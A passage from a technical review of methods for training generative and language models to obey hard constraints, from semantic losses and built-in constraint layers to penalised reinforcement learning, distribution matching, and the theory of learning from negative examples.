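As an example, suppose a model writes two words, each either X or Y, and the rule requires them to match. It writes XX and YY with probability 0.45 each, and XY and YX with probability 0.05 each, so the rule holds with probability 0.90. If the sample is XX, each position has a 0.9 chance of X given the other, and the approximate probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the sample is XY, the approximate probability is 0.18. The average over samples is 0.756, which is below the true 0.90 but much closer to it than the 0.5 obtained by treating the words as independent.

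For GPT-2, the local distribution diverged from the model's own by only 4.8 bits on average, but its entropy was 35 bits against the model's 81, so it covers a much narrower range of texts. The loss therefore penalises violations close to the model's samples and has little or no direct effect on violations unlike any of them. It also takes a lot of computation, because a 20-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has a million single-token variants.

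Ahmed and colleagues first tested the loss on two puzzles. On Sudoku, a small recurrent network filled in the last ten cells of each grid, and the share of valid solutions rose from 22.4% to 28.2%. On maps from the game Warcraft, a network took a map as input and generated a path across it one step at a time. The share of valid paths rose from 76.6% to 79.0%, and the share of paths with the lowest possible cost rose from 62% to 66%.

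The third experiment used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a formula that is true when the text contains no word from a list of slurs and profanities. It started from SGEAT, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own non-toxic outputs. The models generated 25 continuations for each of almost 100,000 prompts, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The last column gives the results when the decoder also blocked the listed words.

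| Training | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | All prompts, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 67.3% | 25.9 | 27.9% |
| SGEAT | 14.1% | 35.7% | 28.7 | 10.7% |
| SGEAT with pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8% | 20.1% | 28.1 | 9.2% |

The added loss reduced toxicity by almost a third and slightly improved fluency compared with SGEAT alone, although both models remained less fluent than the original. It also reduced toxicity more than blocking the listed words did, so training must have suppressed other toxic language too. Most of the remaining toxicity did not depend on the list, since blocking its words lowered the final figure by only 0.6 points. Ahmed and colleagues did not report how often the listed words appeared, so the violation rate for the formula is unknown.

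### Later work on language models

Some later methods choose variables that make the sum easy. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) fine-tunes a model to agree with a set of facts and rules, such as the rule that if a sparrow is a bird, it is also an animal. The formula then links the model's true-or-false judgements of a few statements rather than every token of a long text. In an earlier workshop version, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), the loss helped most when training data were scarce. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on facts that followed from the rules when 5% to 10% of the facts were available, but the two did about equally well on those facts when 75% were available.

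Diffusion language models can avoid the hard sum in another way. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) studies a type in which each intermediate state gives a separate, independent distribution for every position. If "c" has probability 0.7 in the first position, "a" and "u" have 0.3 and 0.5 in the second, and "t" has 0.5 in the third, the probability of "cat" or "cut" is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28. The method uses the gradient of the logarithm of this probability to steer generation, without any training. On 180 patterns, covering data formats and ordinary sentences, between 68% and 96% of outputs complied.

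Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, shows that ordinary likelihood training already includes a semantic loss for each next token whenever the training text obeys the rule. If B is the correct token in the running example, the likelihood loss splits into two parts:

−log 0.60 = −log 0.90 − log(0.60/0.90), or 0.511 = 0.105 + 0.405

The first part is the semantic loss for avoiding A, and the second measures how well the model chooses among the permitted tokens. This helps explain why likelihood training alone removed most of the invalid tokens in Zhang's experiments on formal notation.

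Kim drops the first part of the loss for models that will always run with a program that blocks forbidden tokens. On an artificial task with 12 permitted names out of 61, a model trained this way came within 0.0004 nats of the best possible loss when its final hidden layer had 11 units. A model trained the ordinary way was still 0.054 nats away with 64 units. At least in this small test, learning to avoid forbidden tokens uses capacity that a model could use for other things. The drawback is that training without the first part doesn't teach the model to follow the rule, so the model may break it if the blocking program is missing.

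All these losses are averages over training examples, so good results on most prompts can hide frequent violations on a few. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets a separate limit for each example and relaxes it only where it is too strict. In tests on small language models with constraints on safety, function calling and length, this reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance.

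### Building the rule into the model

An architecture can make forbidden outputs impossible rather than just unlikely. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear equations, such as the requirement that the charges of all the atoms in a material add up to zero. Its models predict a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for each number in the output, and then condition it on the equation. Every sample from the resulting Gaussian satisfies the equation.

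Suppose a model predicts charges of 3 and −1, with variances of 4 and 1, for two atoms whose charges must cancel. The sum is too high by 2. Conditioning on a sum of zero subtracts 1.6 from the first mean and 0.4 from the second, giving 1.4 and −1.4. The first mean moves more because its variance is four times as large. Moving to the nearest valid point would instead give 2 and −2, which is less probable under the model's distribution.

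Li and colleagues trained image generators on pictures adjusted to have the same overall brightness. Ordinary diffusion models broke this rule in at least 99.9% of their samples, which is unsurprising because the rule is an exact equation between continuous numbers. Models with the constraint built in never broke it, and their images were slightly more realistic by a standard measure. On a simulated chemical reactor, the version with built-in constraints had an average squared error of 4.3 (in units of 10⁻⁴), compared with 18.3 for a plain network and 260.8 for a network trained with a penalty for breaking physical laws.

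For discrete outputs, a layer can compute the filtered distribution directly if the formula compiles and the network's distribution is simple enough. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the semantic loss when a language model writes the formulas. The layer requires much more confidence in the formula, because it can never produce a valid output that the formula wrongly excludes, whereas the semantic loss only biases the network against that output.

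Rules can also be built into a full language model if a program can check each next token. Vieira and colleagues change the output layer so that non-standard tokenizations have zero probability for any setting of the model's parameters. They then fine-tune the model on text while keeping it close to the original, which frees the parameters previously used to learn the standard tokenizations.

### Measuring how badly an output breaks the rule

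Some rules are too complicated to build into the model but have a natural measure of how far an output is from satisfying them. For balls bouncing in a box, this could be how deeply two balls overlap. Liang and colleagues require the measure to be differentiable and to equal zero only for permitted outputs. Its gradient then gives the direction to move the balls apart.

Their method, MBM++, applies this to diffusion models, which turn noise into an output through many small steps. At each step, the frozen original model predicts the finished output, and a program computes the gradient of the violation measure at that prediction. A small trainable network feeds this gradient into the model as an extra input. The method also subtracts the gradient from the model's prediction, with a weight that grows as the noise disappears. Training uses the ordinary denoising loss, so the small network learns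 to keep the outputs realistic while the correction pushes them towards satisfying the constraint. In the idealised theory, the weight becomes infinite at the end and the outputs follow the filtered distribution.

| Violations | Original diffusion model | Correction without training | MBM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls overlapping | 38.12% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Balls crossing a wall | 6.29% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
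| Cars leaving the road | 8.12% | 0.29% | 0.44% |
| Cars colliding | 0.39% | 0.32% | 0.27% |

Applying the correction without training removed slightly more violations than MBM++ in three of the four rows, but it distorted the model more. An estimate of how well the model fits real trajectories fell by 5.4 points on the balls without training, and by 1.1 with MBM++. On the traffic data, MBM++ also predicted the cars' paths more accurately than the original model did. A version for flow matching, a related type of generator, left 2.35% of the balls overlapping. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not eliminate all violations.

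### Rules that fit neither form

A logical formula needs conditions that a program can read from the output, and a violation measure needs outputs that can change by small amounts. Code that must compile often meets neither requirement. A program either compiles or fails, and changing one token can switch the result, so there is no gradient to follow. A formula for every valid program up to a certain length exists in principle, but its circuit could be far too large to build.

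Rules about tone and meaning are harder still. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues give the example "he's got some attitude!", whose snarky tone doesn't come from any particular word. A neural classifier may recognise the tone, but turning the classifier into a circuit is impractical, since compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard.

A classifier's score is differentiable, however, and Ahmed, Belem and colleagues use it in place of a formula. They draw a sample, approximate the classifier around it with a linear function, and estimate the average score of similar texts under the same product of conditionals as in the pseudo-semantic loss. They then use these estimates to reweight the candidates for the next token during generation, with no training. In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, more than 95% of outputs complied according to the classifier.

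## Penalties in the reward, and training towards the filtered distribution

Reinforcement learning can train a model to follow rules that have no compact formula or useful gradient, as long as a program can check each finished output. A penalty on violations alone does nothing to preserve variety, so developers usually subtract a second term from the expected reward, equal to β times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. A larger β penalizes moving away from the reference more heavily.

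### The best distribution for a given penalty

Let p be the reference model's distribution and r(x) the reward for output x. The objective for a distribution q is

Σ_x q(x) r(x) − β Σ_x q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

Because r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ_x q(x) log( q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/β)) )

Let W be the total of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and define q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / W. The objective is then

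β log W − β KL(q ‖ q*)

Only the divergence depends on q, and it is zero when q equals q*. The best distribution is therefore q*, which is the reference times exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) give this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to express how far any other distribution scores below the best one, which is exactly β times its divergence from q*.

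Now let the reward be 0 for permitted outputs and −c for forbidden ones. (A reward of 1 for permitted outputs and 0 for forbidden ones has the same optimum as c = 1, since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.) The optimum is

q*(x) = p(x)/W if x is permitted, and q*(x) = p(x) exp(−c/β)/W if x is forbidden.

The penalty thus multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−c/β). In the running example, token A has probability 0.10, so the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. With c/β = 5 they fall to 0.00075, which is a violation rate of about 0.075%. A rate of one in a million requires c/β of about 11.6, and each further tenfold reduction requires another 2.3. Even for a model that breaks the rule 999 times in 1,000, c/β of about 20.7 is enough to reach one in a million.

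The permitted outputs keep their relative probabilities because the formula divides them all by the same W. For the four tokens, this is the same as lowering A's logit by c/β and leaving the other logits unchanged. As c/β grows, q* approaches the filtered distribution f. Kruszewski and colleagues calculate the total variation distance between q* and f, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. This distance equals the remaining violation rate, so at c/β = 5 it is 0.00075.

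### Why training can miss the optimum

In theory, then, a modest penalty almost eliminates violations. Kruszewski and colleagues used β = 0.001 with a reward of 1 for two of their baselines, which makes c/β 1,000 and the optimal violation rate practically zero. If violations remain after such training, they have some cause other than too small a penalty.

A smaller β brings the optimum closer to f, but it also makes a collapsed model score almost as well. The table shows the objective for three distributions in the running example when c is 1:

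| β | Original model | B every time | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.100 | −0.102 | −0.021 |
| 0.05 | −0.100 | −0.026 | −0.005 |
| 0.001 | −0.100 | −0.0005 | −0.0001 |

At β = 0.2, always choosing B is no better than leaving the model untrained. At β = 0.001, always choosing B captures more than 99% of the available improvement, so the model gains little by keeping C and D. Kruszewski and colleagues similarly argue that the reward term increasingly dominates the gradient as β shrinks, and they attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to this. The reward also acts only on sampled outputs, so violations too rare to be sampled go unpenalised.

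### When the penalty competes with another reward

Developers usually add the penalty to a reward for something else, such as helpfulness, so the optimum depends on both. If forbidden outputs earn g more of the other reward than permitted ones do, the odds of a violation at the optimum are exp((g − c)/β) times their starting value. With β = 0.2, c = 1 and a starting rate of 10%, the optimal violation rate is 0.075% if g is 0, about 1.5% if g is 0.6, and 23% if g is 1.2. In the last case, the model breaks the rule more often after training than before, because the extra reward exceeds the penalty. The other reward also changes the proportions among permitted outputs, so a large penalty leads to the filtered version of the model that the other reward alone would have produced, rather than the filtered version of the reference model.

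A developer seldom knows g in advance and so cannot calculate the right c. A Lagrange multiplier avoids the guess. The developer sets a limit on the average cost, and training adjusts the weight of the penalty to meet it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, with one learned model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. The paper starts from the requirement that every possible response be safe. Because that is so hard to guarantee, it replaces the requirement with a limit on expected harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a loop of the same kind:

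1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
2. If the average cost is above the limit, the multiplier λ rises. If it is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.
3. A policy-gradient step raises the reward minus λ times the cost.

With β = 0.2 and a limit of 1% in the running example, λ should settle at about 0.48. If forbidden outputs earn 0.6 more of the other reward, λ should settle at 1.08, without anyone having to measure the 0.6. Without the competing reward, a limit of one in a million needs a λ of about 2.3. No finite λ is enough for a limit of exactly zero, so λ would keep rising for as long as training continued.

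### What a limit on the average can hide

The cost in these methods is usually a graded score, negative for safe replies and positive for unsafe ones. A very safe reply can therefore offset an unsafe one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second reply is unsafe.

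They also produced the effect in training. One experiment began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the average limit made it no safer, because the model already satisfied the constraint and only its helpfulness was left to improve.

Their remedy is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0). The two costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so a very safe reply can't offset an unsafe one. The average of these rectified costs is zero only if no reply is unsafe. In each batch, the algorithm trains safe replies on helpfulness alone and unsafe ones on helpfulness minus λ times the cost. With the same starting model, this reduced the number of unsafe replies. But λ stays finite in training, so the calculation of the optimum still applies and some violations remain.

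Rectifying the costs stops one reply's negative cost from cancelling another's positive cost, but the average still doesn't show which prompts fail. A violation rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails once in 100 attempts, or that one prompt in 100 fails every time. The second case is far more dangerous if the failing prompts are the ones malicious users send.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that training meets even the average limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected cost exceeds the limit. It rejects limits on individual samples, arguing that they would turn training into a brittle attempt to reduce the single worst violation.

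### A separate limit for each example

Hounie and colleagues tried limits on individual samples, and their results count against that objection, at least for small models. Their method uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but the multipliers work in much the same way. Each training example has its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates that example's limit and falls when the model complies. An extra quadratic penalty makes the optimisation more stable. Where a limit is too strict, the method can loosen it for that example, subject to a separate penalty for loosening. Increasing this second penalty brings the limits back towards their original values.

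In the safety experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference. For each unsafe training prompt, the probability of a refusal had to exceed a threshold. For each safe prompt, it had to stay below another threshold, so that the model could not comply by refusing everything. They compared this with a fixed penalty, with a limit on the average, and with SafeDPO, a preference loss adapted to safety:

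| Training | KL from the reference on ordinary requests | Harmless replies to test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO (two settings) | 1.4 and 1.0 | 45% and 47% |
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average limit (two settings) | 0.37 and 5 | 53% and 78% |
| Limit per example | 0.20 | 96% |
| Limit per example, loosened (two settings) | 0.12 and 0.09 | 77% and 60% |

The model with separate limits was the safest and, apart from its own loosened versions, the closest to the reference. On another set of harmful prompts, it refused every time, and its win rate on a test of helpfulness fell by 5%. The other methods' win rates fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. A single multiplier has to be large enough for the hardest prompts, which makes it larger than the easy ones need.

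Separate limits helped most in the worst cases. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09 with separate limits, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a second task, which ranked search passages, the averages were 2.4, 120 and 105. Hounie and colleagues also tried tightening the average limit and raising the fixed penalty on the ranking task. Raising the penalty reduced moderate violations, but the largest ones persisted under both changes.

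Even so, a classifier judged as harmful 4% of the best model's replies to one test set. The method has multipliers only for training examples, so it doesn't force the model to treat new prompts the same way.

### Choosing the target first

In distribution matching, the developer specifies the distribution the model should have and then trains the model to reduce its divergence from that target, rather than setting a reward and accepting whatever distribution results. For a hard constraint, the target is the filtered distribution f. Sampling from f directly is slow when few outputs comply, but scoring a given output is easy because it requires only the output's probability under the original model and whether the output passes the checker.

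Khalifa and colleagues used this fact in 2020 to train GPT-2 towards f without drawing from f. A sampling model, at first a copy of the original, produces an output x. The weight of x is zero if x is forbidden, and otherwise it is the original model's probability of x divided by the sampling model's. Training moves the parameters of the trained model π along the weight times ∇ log π(x), which on average lowers the forward divergence KL(f ‖ π). Whenever the trained model is estimated to be closer to f than the sampling model is, a copy of it becomes the new sampling model. This matters when permitted outputs are rare, because a better sampling model produces more permitted examples to learn from.

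The weight looks like a reward, but it depends on how often the model already produces the output. Suppose that the model samples for itself and has drifted as in the earlier example of targeted negative training. After dividing by the constant Z, the weight is f(x)/π(x):

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted model | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Plain reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight f/π | 0 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.85 |
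| Push from plain reward | −0.048 | +0.035 | +0.011 | +0.002 |
| Push from weight f/π | −0.050 | −0.033 | +0.058 | +0.026 |

The plain reward makes the drift worse, as unlikelihood did. The weight corrects it with the same pushes as the forward KL loss in that example. Both rows of pushes include a baseline equal to the average score. Korbak and colleagues proved in 2022 that subtracting such a baseline does not bias distribution matching. In their experiments, the baseline improved compliance and made training more stable with small batches.

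Khalifa and colleagues tested 17 rules, such as requiring a particular word in every text or a "very positive" tone according to a classifier. Plain REINFORCE complied quickly but moved far from GPT-2 and produced text like "performance performance performance". A reward equal to the target's own score was worse. For the positive tone, all 10,000 samples were "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" A KL-penalised reward, whose optimum should preserve variety, produced that sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times. Distribution matching kept the outputs varied and came closest to f, but it was slower, and its average compliance was still below 100% after 30,000 steps.

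The same framework covers rules about proportions, such as a requirement that half of all biographies describe women. The target again multiplies the original probabilities by an exponential factor, with a finite weight that the proportion determines. A hard constraint is the limiting case in which the weight becomes infinite. Khalifa and colleagues combined the two types in four experiments on a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies. Every biography had to concern one profession, and half had to describe women:

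| Required profession | Complied before | Complied after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

The rarer the profession was at the start, the more violations remained, from 7% for sports to 25% for science. These are large improvements, but they would be poor results for a rule that allows no exceptions.

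### Python functions that compile

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) applied the method to code in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*. They trained a 117-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on short Python functions. They checked the syntax of each generated function with a standard Python routine that doesn't run the code. Only 56% of the original model's functions passed.

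REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for passing raised the success rate quickly, mainly because the model learned to write one-line functions, which offer fewer chances for mistakes. Two standard measures of diversity also improved. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to the shorter outputs, so the measures did not reflect the damage. When the reward was the target's score for the function, the success rate stayed flat for a while and then jumped to 100%. By then the model was writing the same short function every time.

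Distribution matching steadily raised the success rate and reduced the distance to f, and the generated functions lost little length or complexity. The model also became slightly better at predicting held-out code written by people, but some of its functions still failed to compile. The method worked only for code generated without a prompt, because the algorithm assumed a single normalising constant Z, and Z differs between prompts.

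### A family of divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues removed that restriction and made the choice of divergence adjustable. Their target for each prompt is again f, with incorrect answers as the forbidden outputs. To estimate Z for a prompt, they sample answers from the current model and average the ratio of each answer's probability under the original model to its probability under the current one, counting incorrect answers as zero. Four answers per prompt were enough, and estimating Z from 128 answers sampled from the original model brought no clear benefit.

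Their method, α-DPG, uses the α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward divergence KL(f ‖ π) at α = 0 to the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ f) as α approaches 1. In practice, α changes the score that an answer receives:

score(x) = min( (f(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

The cap of 10 keeps a few rare answers from dominating an update. An incorrect answer scores −1 for every α below 1. For correct answers, α controls how much rarity affects the score. For example, output D in the drifted model above has a ratio of 1.85, which the formula turns into 1.85 at α = 0, 1.36 at α = 0.5 and 1.001 at α = 0.999, before subtracting 1. When α is close to 1, every correct answer gets nearly the same score, and the method becomes ordinary REINFORCE. At α = 0, it is the method of Khalifa and colleagues. Sampling from the original model, deleting the bad outputs and training on the rest also minimises the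 forward divergence, but this uses a fixed pool of samples and can overfit to them.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove a formula that shows what α trades. Let s be the share of the model's outputs that are permitted, and let π⁺ be the model's distribution over those outputs alone, rescaled to sum to one. Then

D_α(π, f) = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α · D_α(π⁺, f)

The first term penalises violations, and the second penalises wrong proportions among the permitted outputs. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit unless s is exactly 1, while the second stays finite. At α = 0, the first term is −log s, the semantic loss for the rule.

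They illustrate this with three possible outputs, of which the middle one is forbidden, and a target of (0.5, 0, 0.5):

| Model | Violation rate | Divergence, α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 34% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| Lopsided: (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |

At α = 0, the model with 34% violations is closer to the target, because its permitted outputs are in the right proportions. At α = 0.5 and above, the other model is closer. For a hard constraint, a forward divergence can therefore rank a model with more violations above one with fewer.

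### Results on theorem proving

The experiments used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the verdict on each answer is reliable. Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 solvable problems and tested it on 200 others. The main comparison was with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with their average. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded and how many problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The last column gives the entropy of the earlier theorems used in the proofs, a measure of their variety.

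| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
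| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 2.69 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

The model trained with GRPO scored 15 points higher on a single attempt than the untrained model but solved fewer problems overall. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, it wrote the same proof all 16 times. Training at α = 0.25 improved both measures, and training at α = 0.997 gave the best single-attempt score of any method tested. Training at α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but the model could no longer solve several hard ones within 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, there were only three problems it could no longer solve.

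Each of the 200 test problems counts for half a point. At 256 attempts, α = 0.25 has a substantial lead of 15 problems over GRPO. Its lead over GRPO with a strong KL penalty is three problems, which could easily be chance. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model.

The strong KL penalty also allows a rough check of the formula for the optimum. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, c/β is 10, so the odds of a failed proof on each problem should fall by a factor of about 22,000. Frequent failures should then remain only on problems that the original model almost never solved. The failure rate on a single attempt fell only from 44.7% to 39.3%. Some gap was inevitable, because the test problems were new to the model and training lasted only 200 steps, but this gap is very large.

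If "every proof must be correct" is treated as a hard constraint, the best model violated it 27.8% of the time. This is tolerable in theorem proving, where the checker discards bad proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence could be more worrying when the rule concerns a model's behaviour, and they suggest keeping the checker in use after training. Kim and colleagues do this with GUARD, which first trains a model to approximate f and then draws from it until an output passes. The check ensures that every accepted output complies, and the training reduces the number of draws needed. The biography model that reached 74.7% on scientists would need 1.3 draws on average, compared with about 83 for the original model.

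### Penalising only changes among permitted outputs

An ordinary KL penalty resists the removal of violations as well as the loss of variety. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise by splitting KL(p ‖ π) into three parts. They measure the change in the total share of correct answers, the change in proportions among correct answers, and the change in proportions among incorrect ones. Only the second is worth preventing. The paper's method, CoKL, therefore maximises

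s − β KL(f ‖ π⁺)

Every distribution that maximises this objective has s = 1 and π⁺ = f, whatever the value of β. The full KL penalty always leaves some violations at its optimum, and how many depends heavily on its direction. In the running example with β = 0.2, the violation rate is 0.075% with a reverse KL penalty and about 1.7% with a forward one. At β = 0.001, it is practically zero with the reverse penalty and about one in 10,000 with the forward one. CoKL is therefore a sizeable improvement on forward penalties, but a negligible one on reverse penalties with a small β.

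Before training, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and the method stores its correct answers, discarding any prompt on which it had none. The method's gradient raises the probability of correct answers sampled from the reference and lowers that of correct answers sampled from the current model. The two effects cancel when the current model gives correct answers in the same proportions as the reference. The paper reports that this balances learning new tasks and keeping old abilities better than other forms of regularisation. However, its guarantee of full compliance assumes an ideal optimiser that can choose any distribution. A network with a softmax output cannot reach that optimum, and the Lean experiment shows that training can stop very far from it.

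## How negative samples are found

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that training a model only on permitted outputs, without collecting forbidden ones, usually fails to teach it the rule if it must also keep the full range of permitted outputs.

Kalavasis and colleagues study a learner that sees random permitted examples and must generate new ones. The permitted outputs form an unknown infinite set, and the learner knows only a list of candidate sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that an algorithm can always eventually stop producing forbidden outputs, although theirs sacrifices variety. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for most lists of candidates, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can avoid every forbidden output and still cover every permitted one, however many examples it sees. If the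 learner also sees forbidden examples, it can do both for every countable list.

For example, suppose that the outputs are whole numbers and the rule forbids at most one number. After a million permitted examples, many numbers still haven't appeared, and the learner can't tell whether one of them is forbidden. The model risks a violation if it produces all of them and may lose a permitted output if it avoids any. A single forbidden example would show which number to avoid and that all the others are permitted.

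The learner may also be able to ask whether particular outputs are permitted. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that when full coverage isn't required, an unlimited number of such questions lets an algorithm eventually solve more problems, but a finite number doesn't. Even a few questions can still reduce the number of examples needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves this for finite lists of candidates, where each well-chosen question rules out at least one.

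### Learning with a validity oracle

Hanneke and colleagues study a different cause of invalid outputs, which is that the model may be too simple to match the data. Their learner receives random examples from the true distribution, all of them valid, and a family of models to choose from. It can also query an oracle that labels any given output as valid or invalid. They judge the result in two ways:

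- Coverage measures how much probability the model gives to new examples from the true distribution. The loss for each example has an upper limit, so a model can give some of them zero probability without an infinite penalty.
- Validity is one minus the violation rate.

The learner must produce a model whose coverage loss is within ε₁ of that of the best fully valid model in the family and whose violation rate is at most ε₂.

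They illustrate the problem with models that spread their outputs evenly over a rectangle. For example, suppose the valid points form a cross made of two bars, each 10 units long and 1 unit wide, and the data cover the cross evenly. Maximum likelihood picks the smallest rectangle containing all the data, which is a 10-by-10 square with 81% of its area outside the cross. A rectangle that matches one bar never produces an invalid point and still covers 53% of the data. Likelihood training rejects this rectangle because it misses some of the data, so the learner needs the oracle to discover that it is the better choice.

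Finding the best valid model can take a very large number of queries if the learner must return a member of the family. Suppose each model in the family outputs 0 half the time and one other number the rest of the time. The data consist only of zeros, and only one of the other numbers is valid. The learner has to find that number by trial and error, which takes about half a million queries on average if there are a million candidates. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise when each model spreads its outputs evenly over a box in d dimensions, because each query may rule out only one of exponentially many candidate boxes. By their proof, the learner needs at least about 11,000 queries in 2,160 dimensions and about 240 million in 4,320.

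A learner that may return any distribution can solve the example with the secret number immediately, by always outputting 0. In general, Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Among the models that give zero probability to every invalid output found so far, choose the one with the best coverage of the data.
2. Draw samples from this model and ask the oracle about each of them.
3. If all the samples are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list and go back to the first step.
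4. If this hasn't succeeded after a fixed number of rounds, pick one of the models at random and filter its outputs. The filter lets an output through only if a model from a later round could also produce it, and otherwise substitutes an output known to be valid.

The filter works because the later models exclude every invalid output found earlier. Any invalid output they still allow was probably too rare to appear in the samples. The number of queries grows only polynomially, in proportion to 1/ε₂ and the square of 1/ε₁, so a violation rate ten times lower takes ten times as many queries.

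A language model can't carry out the first step exactly, since its softmax never assigns any output a probability of exactly zero. However, most on-policy methods are based on the loop of sampling from the current model, labelling the samples and training again.

The learner needs exponentially many queries only in the worst case. In *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) show that it needs none if the family contains the true distribution and training uses the ordinary log loss. A model that often produces invalid outputs has less probability left for the valid data, so with enough data its log loss will be worse than the true distribution's. The number of examples required grows in proportion to 1/ε₂ when ε₂ is small. If the family doesn't contain the true distribution but the boundary between valid and invalid outputs is simple, a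 limited number of queries is often enough. The learner labels samples from its fitted model, trains a classifier on them and removes whatever the classifier rejects.

The case without queries requires training data with no violations, but text from the web contains plenty of insecure code and abuse. This limits its relevance to large neural networks, though it may seem the more relevant case because they are much more flexible than rectangles.

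### Four sources of negatives

In practice, developers get forbidden outputs from four main sources:

| Source | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Correct translations with the wrong language tag | Cheap and almost unlimited | May not resemble the model's own mistakes |
| Existing data | Code from before a security fix | Real mistakes, often with a correction | Covers only the kinds of mistake that someone recorded |
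| Annotated model outputs | Replies with the toxic words marked | Mistakes that the original model makes | Labels cost money, and the mistakes change as training proceeds |
| On-policy samples | Programs that a compiler rejects during training | Mistakes that the model makes now | Needs a checker for every sample, and violations become rare |

Rules and existing data can supply violations that the model almost never produces, which is useful for rare but serious failures. They can also waste training on outputs the model would never have written. Annotating the model's own outputs avoids this problem at first.

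### Negative data in engineering design

In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) measured how much negative samples add to ordinary training data. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random noise into designs and a discriminator learns to tell those designs from real ones. In their version, the discriminator classifies designs as permitted, forbidden or generated. They trained the generator to produce designs that the discriminator classifies as permitted.

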